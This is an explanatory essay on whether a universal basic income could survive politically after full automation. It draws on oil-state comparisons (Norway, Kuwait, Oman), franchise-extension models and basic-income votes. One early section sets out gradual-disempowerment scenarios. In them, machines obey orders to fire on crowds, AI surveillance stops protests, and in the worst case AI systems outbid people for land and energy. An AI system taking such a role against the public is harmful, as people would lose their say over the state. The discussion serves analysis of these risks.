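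People might still compete for status if paid work ended. If most people lived on the same payment while a few owned the machines, owning them could replace having a good job as the mark of success.

Studies of unemployment apply best to the transition, when some people live on the payment while others still work. Those without jobs would have enough money, but they could lose status and daily activity. Young people might find this hardest, because a 22-year-old who has never had a job can't easily think of not working as retirement.

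## Would the payment survive politically?

People who gave up work to live on a universal payment would have little to fall back on if a later government cut it. Few could return to a trade after fifteen years away, and full automation might leave no paid work to return to. The payment would therefore have to last for decades, under governments that had no part in creating it.

The main reason to doubt that the payment would last is that automation could make governments less dependent on their people. Governments have always needed citizens to pay taxes, work and serve in the army, so a government that neglects them loses money and power. If machines supplied the revenue, the work and the soldiers, a government would lose much less by neglecting its people.

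### What governments have needed people for

People influence a government deliberately by voting, protesting or going to court, but also without trying, because it can't function unless most of them work, pay taxes and obey the law. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this dependence may do more than elections to keep governments responsive. States that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had to build schools and extend political rights. They write that investment in education under autocratic rule in South Korea and Taiwan helped bring about democracy two generations later.

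AI could weaken governments' dependence on their citizens. A government funded by taxes from AI companies has less reason to make its citizens more productive. Machines might obey whoever controls them, even when ordered to fire on a crowd, which human soldiers can refuse to do. Better surveillance could also let governments stop protests before they grow.

This outcome could come about without anyone intending it, because each state has reason to automate its army and administration when its rivals are doing so. Elections could continue while officials came to rely on AI systems for advice and enforcement. In the milder future that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live comfortably on a basic income or investments but have less and less influence over what the economy produces. In the worst one, AI systems outbid them for land and energy, and they can't afford necessities. *Why do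 we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If AI never learned to do some essential work, governments would still need the people who did it.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare this future to the politics of oil in The Intelligence Curse, a 2025 essay series. They argue that states and companies invest in people because people bring in money or can threaten those in power. A government that gets its money from oil or minerals doesn't depend on most citizens for revenue, so better schools bring in almost nothing extra. Economists use the term "resource curse" for the tendency of countries rich in natural resources to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. The Democratic Republic of Congo has minerals worth an estimated $24 trillion, yet nearly three quarters of its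 people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

Drago and Laine expect governments funded by taxes on AI companies to neglect their people too. They write that parents may always want human teachers, but governments would have no financial reason to fund the schools. They think the neglect would be worse than in oil states, because oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, and oil states still need people to run their ministries and armies. A state that taxed its AI companies to fund a universal payment could also fall behind rival countries.

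One suggestion is to watch where governments get their money. Company taxes made up 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 30 per cent of Norway's revenue and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's, and mining provides about a third of Congo's. But Norway and Congo get almost the same share of their revenue from natural resources, and their people live very different lives, so the source of a government's money can't by itself explain how it treats its citizens.

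### Why elites shared power in the past

The rich men who governed Britain gave poorer men the vote in reforms of 1832, 1867 and 1884. Taxes then rose from 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to 19 per cent in 1927. The Gini coefficient for income in England and Wales fell from 0.63 in 1871 to 0.44 in 1901, partly because more workers became skilled. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that the elite shared the vote because it feared a revolution and nobody would have believed a promise of money unless it came with votes.

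Suppose nine poor villagers earn 4 a year each and one rich villager earns 64. If taxes go above 50 per cent, everyone switches to untaxed work at home, so 50 per cent is the highest useful rate. Sharing the revenue from a 50 per cent tax equally among all ten would leave each poor villager with 7. A revolution would destroy nearly half of the village's output but leave each poor villager with 6 a year permanently.

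The poor can organise a revolution only in some years, and the rich villager has no reason to share in the others. If the threat returns in two years out of three, the poor average 6 a year, which is just enough to stop them revolting. If it returns in one year out of ten, they average 4.3 and do better to revolt while they can. To prevent that, the rich villager gives them the vote. The poor set the tax at 50 per cent every year, and the rich villager keeps 37 instead of losing everything.

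A poor population that is always ready to revolt may get money without democracy, because the threat of revolt is enough to make a promise of future payments believable. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, created a welfare state without extending the vote.

If automated police and soldiers defended the rich villager so well that a revolution left each poor person with only 3 a year, the poor would do better to stay at 4, and the rich villager would not need to offer money or votes. But the model explains only how democracies begin, because it assumes that nobody can take the vote away again. Acemoglu and Robinson also accept that changing values, rivalry within the elite and pressure from the middle class helped extend the vote, especially to women. The more these mattered, the less democracy depends on the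 threat of revolt.

### Would sharing become easier?

Trammell and Patel argue that, as long as democracy lasts, full automation should make redistribution easier. Governments now hesitate to tax high incomes heavily because doing so might discourage hard work and new businesses. That reason disappears when machines do the work and the income goes to whoever happens to own them. But heavy taxes would still discourage saving, and Trammell and Patel expect the harm from that to grow.

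They also dispute that people lose all power when they stop being useful. People can also have power because they are able to cause damage, and AI may give more people that ability, for example by making biological weapons easier to build. They don't want citizens to blackmail one another, but they argue that a society could deliberately give people enough leverage to demand a say, just as people whose jobs no longer keep them fit can go to the gym.

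Exercise is voluntary and harmless to others, but any government would try to stop its citizens from acquiring dangerous weapons, and AI would help it do so. The argument works better for lawful forms of power, such as voting shares or a public right to veto certain uses of machines. People would have to obtain these while they still had bargaining power.

Weinzierl gives the owners a reason to pay. Standard theory often implies that governments shouldn't tax income from capital, yet most countries tax dividends, interest and profits. He thinks one reason is that taxes make an economic system acceptable to the people living under it. If a few owners of AI had gained enormously, this benefit could far outweigh the harm from lower investment. The owners would benefit too, because ownership depends on courts and laws that other people respect.

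Owners have reason to pay for legitimacy only if losing it would have consequences for them. An owner whose property is protected by robots might value it less than a factory owner who needs workers to turn up. Weinzierl's argument assumes that people still control AI, and he doubts that taxing AI would mean much if they didn't.

### Norway and Kuwait

Oil states provide evidence about what governments do with money that doesn't come from their citizens' work. Norway's oil fund was worth 22,683 billion kroner in mid-2026, according to *The investments* (2026) by NBIM, the fund's manager. That is about 4.2 million kroner per resident. The government plans to spend 608.4 billion kroner of oil money in 2027, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026). That is about $64 billion, or $11,700 per resident. The money goes into the general budget alongside taxes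 and helps pay for services and pensions, rather than going to Norwegians as cheques.

Kuwait expects $41.7 billion of oil revenue in its 2026–27 budget, according to Zawya, or about $9,800 per resident. But around two thirds of its residents are foreign workers and their families, and the state reserves most benefits for its roughly 1.5 million citizens. The oil revenue comes to about $28,000 per citizen.

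Freedom House, an American organisation, scores countries on political rights and civil liberties. The scores below come from its reports *Norway* (2026) and *Kuwait*.

| | Norway | Kuwait |
|---|---|---|
| Oil money in the yearly budget | About $64 billion | $41.7 billion |
| Per resident | $11,700 | $9,800 |
| Main ways people receive it | Public services and pensions | Government jobs, free services and cheap energy |
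| Political rights, out of 40 | 39 | 7 |
| Overall freedom score, out of 100 | 99 | 30 |
| National parliament | Elected | Dissolved in 2024 |

*The case for an Arabian Universal Basic Income* (Hertog, 2020) reports that citizens of the Gulf monarchies receive free education and health care, cheap energy and, most important, an implicit guarantee of a government job. In Kuwait, more than 402,000 citizens work in the public sector, according to Times Kuwait. Salaries and subsidies take up 76 per cent of the budget, about $43,000 for each citizen, though some of that pays or subsidises foreigners. Social support, including welfare payments and marriage grants, comes to only 533 million dinars, Times Kuwait also reports, or about $1,200 a citizen. Kuwaitis therefore get something like a high income, but mostly on condition that they go to work.

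Kuwait collects almost no tax from its citizens and relies on foreigners for much of its labour, yet it spends heavily on its citizens. This is evidence against the prediction that governments will neglect people they don't need. But Kuwaitis have few ways to defend these benefits. Courts have convicted several former members of parliament over their opposition to its dissolution, on charges that included insulting the emir. By late 2025 the government had also taken citizenship from more than 50,000 people, about 3 per cent of all citizens, on the grounds that they had obtained it illegally. If a universal payment went only to citizens, a government could exclude people from it by revoking their citizenship.

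Kuwait's benefits are also under financial pressure, since the government expects to spend $85 billion this year and collect $53 billion. The IMF (2026) advises it to raise fuel, electricity and water prices, cap public hiring and give cash only to vulnerable groups. If the emir followed this advice, Kuwaitis would have no elected parliament in which to oppose it. Saudis have even less say. Freedom House gives Saudi Arabia 1 point out of 40 for political rights and lists oil-funded spending among the government's means of political control, according to Sanad's *Freedom House*.

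Other rulers with oil have shared almost nothing. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both earned slightly over $8,000 a person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat ruled each country throughout that period. Oman's child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109.

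Eibl and Hertog argue that Oman's rulers spent oil money to reduce support for an organised movement that wanted to overthrow them. Across oil-rich countries, secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher in the fifteen years after such a threat began than in oil states without one. Separatist movements had no such effect, since better schools don't satisfy a demand for independence. Eibl and Hertog expect the benefits to last after the threat has passed, because cutting them would give opponents a cause. But Drago and Laine argue that a ruler who buys off the public can return to repression later, and that AI surveillance and drones would make revolt far less of a threat.

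Norway didn't need a revolt because it had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for decades before it found oil. The Intelligence Curse cites a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. The United States, where most of the leading AI companies are, had elections long before AI, so it is more like Norway than Kuwait. Norway's history shows how a democracy can handle a windfall. But Norway still gets most of its revenue from other sources and still needs its people to work, so we can't infer from this what a democracy would do if it needed nobody's labour.

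### Do universal payments have more defenders?

A payment's political survival may depend on how many voters gain from it. In the earlier example of ten earners, a universal payment of 10,000 left everyone but the two richest better off. A targeted scheme could give the four poorest the same gain with a tax of 6.4 per cent, but the four middle earners would lose about 2,500 each. Eight of the ten would therefore have a reason to vote for the universal scheme, but only four for the targeted one.

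In 1998 the Swedish sociologists Walter Korpi and Joakim Palme found a similar pattern among rich democracies. Countries that aimed benefits at the poor reduced poverty and inequality less because they spent less in total, which the two called the paradox of redistribution. Supporters of basic income often cite this finding, but Korpi and Palme also had doubts about flat payments. The systems that did best gave higher earners larger pensions and unemployment benefits, which kept them from turning to private insurance and losing interest in the public scheme. By this reasoning, a modest equal payment might not keep middle-class support, although a high one could.

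Later research has weakened the finding. In 2013 Ive Marx and colleagues repeated the comparison with more countries and newer data, and found that countries targeting benefits at the poor no longer redistributed less. American experience is also mixed. In 1996 Congress replaced the main cash welfare programme with fixed grants to the states, which have since lost about half their value to inflation, while Social Security pensions have risen with prices. But pensioners had paid contributions, and they vote in large numbers. In 2021 Congress paid nearly all families with children up to $300 a month per child, then let the payments lapse after six months.

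Automation would shrink this advantage of universal payments. If nine in ten people had no income, a scheme for the poor would also have nine in ten people defending it. The danger would then be that a majority could no longer get its way, rather than that the scheme had too few supporters.

### Is a high payment safer than a basic one?

A high payment would give more people a reason to defend it, but also give its opponents more reason to attack it. In the ten-person village after automation, an 11 per cent tax costs the owner 27 a year and a 30 per cent tax costs 73, so the owner could rationally spend almost three times as much to abolish the larger one. Each worker would lose half of their income if the village abolished the smaller payment, and nearly three quarters if it abolished the larger.

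That dependence gives leverage to whoever controls the payment. A government might suspend it for people who break certain laws or take part in banned protests. The threat of suspension would probably stop people from protesting if the payment made up nearly all of their household's income, though it might not if the payment made up a sixth.

On the other hand, people can save part of a high payment. Someone who saved $15,000 of a $60,000 payment every year, at a return of 5 per cent, would have about $496,000 after twenty years, which would bring in almost $25,000 a year. That is more than twice a basic income of $10,000. A payment that only covered necessities would leave nothing to save. Savings protect people against a cut only if the state respects their property, but a government that wanted to punish someone would have to seize their savings as well as cut their payment.

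Research on oil money gives the larger payment some support. Cordella and Onder (2020), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, find that handing over a large share of oil wealth can prevent violent conflict, while a small share can set it off. Direct payments to people prevent conflict most effectively, though passing the money to local governments leads to higher consumption. These findings concern states that people can still fight, so they are weaker evidence about a state with an automated army.

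### Smaller increases instead of cuts

Opponents could shrink the payment without abolishing it. If an American payment of $10,000 grew by one percentage point less each year, recipients would lose $100 each in the first year, too little for most of them to notice. The federal government would save $34 billion that year, almost eight times what all companies and groups together spent on lobbying it in 2024. After twenty years the payment would be about a sixth smaller than otherwise. A few large taxpayers would have good reason to lobby for such a change, while most recipients would have little reason to organise against it.

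In December 2010, Iran cut subsidies on fuel and bread and started paying nearly every resident 455,000 rials a month, then worth about $45. The payment was not indexed to inflation. Prices rose more than fivefold over the next ten years, so it lost over four fifths of its value without any decision to abolish it.

With automatic indexation, politicians have to act openly to slow the payment's growth, which is probably why Social Security has kept up with prices since 1975. But a legislature can always change the law, and Alaska's politicians cut their dividend even though the state constitution protected the fund that paid for it.

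### Cash without control

Some critics on the left think the argument about the size of the payment misses the larger issue. Ava Liu, a legal scholar at Harvard, argues in *Beyond Redistribution* that technology executives present automation as inevitable and basic income as the remedy, which leaves companies in control of the technology while the state pays for the harm. In her view, self-checkout tills and Amazon's warehouse automation reflect managers' wish to cut labour costs rather than technical necessity. If firms know the state will support the people they dismiss, they have less reason to limit automation.

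Liu accepts that a basic income could reduce inequality and help people who lose their jobs. She also wants governments to support technology that makes workers more productive, strengthen unions and employee ownership, and change the rules on data and intellectual property. These measures would have the most effect while companies still need workers. A union can't win concessions by striking when machines can replace all its members, so after full automation only voters, regulators and shareholders could have the control she wants for workers.

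A payment might still give workers more bargaining power in the meantime, since people with another income can stay on strike longer or turn down a bad job. Liu's objection is therefore a much stronger argument against relying on cash alone than against paying it.

### How voters and governments have responded

In the largest vote on a universal payment, held in Switzerland in June 2016, 77 per cent of voters rejected the proposal. It left the amount to parliament, but campaigners suggested 2,500 francs a month for each adult and 625 for each child. The government put the cost at 208 billion francs a year, nearly a third of the country's output. By that measure the payment was high rather than basic, and the Swiss would have had to fund it while most people still worked for a living.

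Smaller proposals have fared little better. In November 2024 more than three quarters of voters in Oregon rejected a 3 per cent tax on large companies' sales that would have funded payments of about $1,600 a year to every resident. Opponents, including the state's Democratic governor, warned that it would raise prices and take money from public services. In October 2025 voters in Hamburg rejected a trial of basic income by about 63 per cent to 37.

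Opinion polls show more support than these votes do. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey, 45 per cent of American adults favoured paying every adult citizen $1,000 a month and 54 per cent opposed it. Two thirds of Democrats were in favour, and nearly eight in ten Republicans were against. In the 2016 European Social Survey, support ranged from 34 per cent in Norway to 80 per cent in Lithuania. People in countries with generous welfare states may see less need for a new payment, or fear that it would replace their existing benefits. All these surveys were taken in societies with plenty of jobs, so they are a poor guide to what people would want if wages collapsed.

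Some American states have also restricted local experiments. Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa and South Dakota passed laws in 2023 and 2024 to stop cities and counties from running guaranteed income programmes. The Texas Supreme Court blocked a plan by Harris County, which includes Houston, to give about 1,900 poor households $500 a month. These bans reflect opposition among Republican politicians to cash without work requirements, but they couldn't stop a federal payment.

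Neither party in Washington has adopted a universal high income. Neither Sanders's fund nor any of the AI taxes proposed in 2026 would guarantee anyone a regular payment, and the administration prefers assets to cash, whereas Musk has called for federal cheques. Bills that haven't passed will lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027. Sanders, Wyden and Kelly will still be in the Senate and can reintroduce theirs, but President Trump could veto any bill that passed.

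During the pandemic, Congress sent most Americans three payments of up to $1,200, $600 and $1,400, with support from presidents of both parties, and stopped once the crisis eased. This resembles the temporary sharing in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, and it is weak evidence that Congress would commit to a permanent payment.

Other governments have moved cautiously. A British minister, Jason Stockwood, said in January 2026 that people in government were discussing some form of basic income for workers who lose their jobs to AI, though it was not official policy. South Korea chose several rural counties for a two-year trial that gives each resident 150,000 won a month, about $100, in vouchers for local shops. The Marshall Islands, a Pacific country of around 40,000 people, went furthest. In November 2025 it began paying every resident citizen about $200 every three months from a trust fund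 that the United States helped finance, partly to compensate for damage from US nuclear tests.
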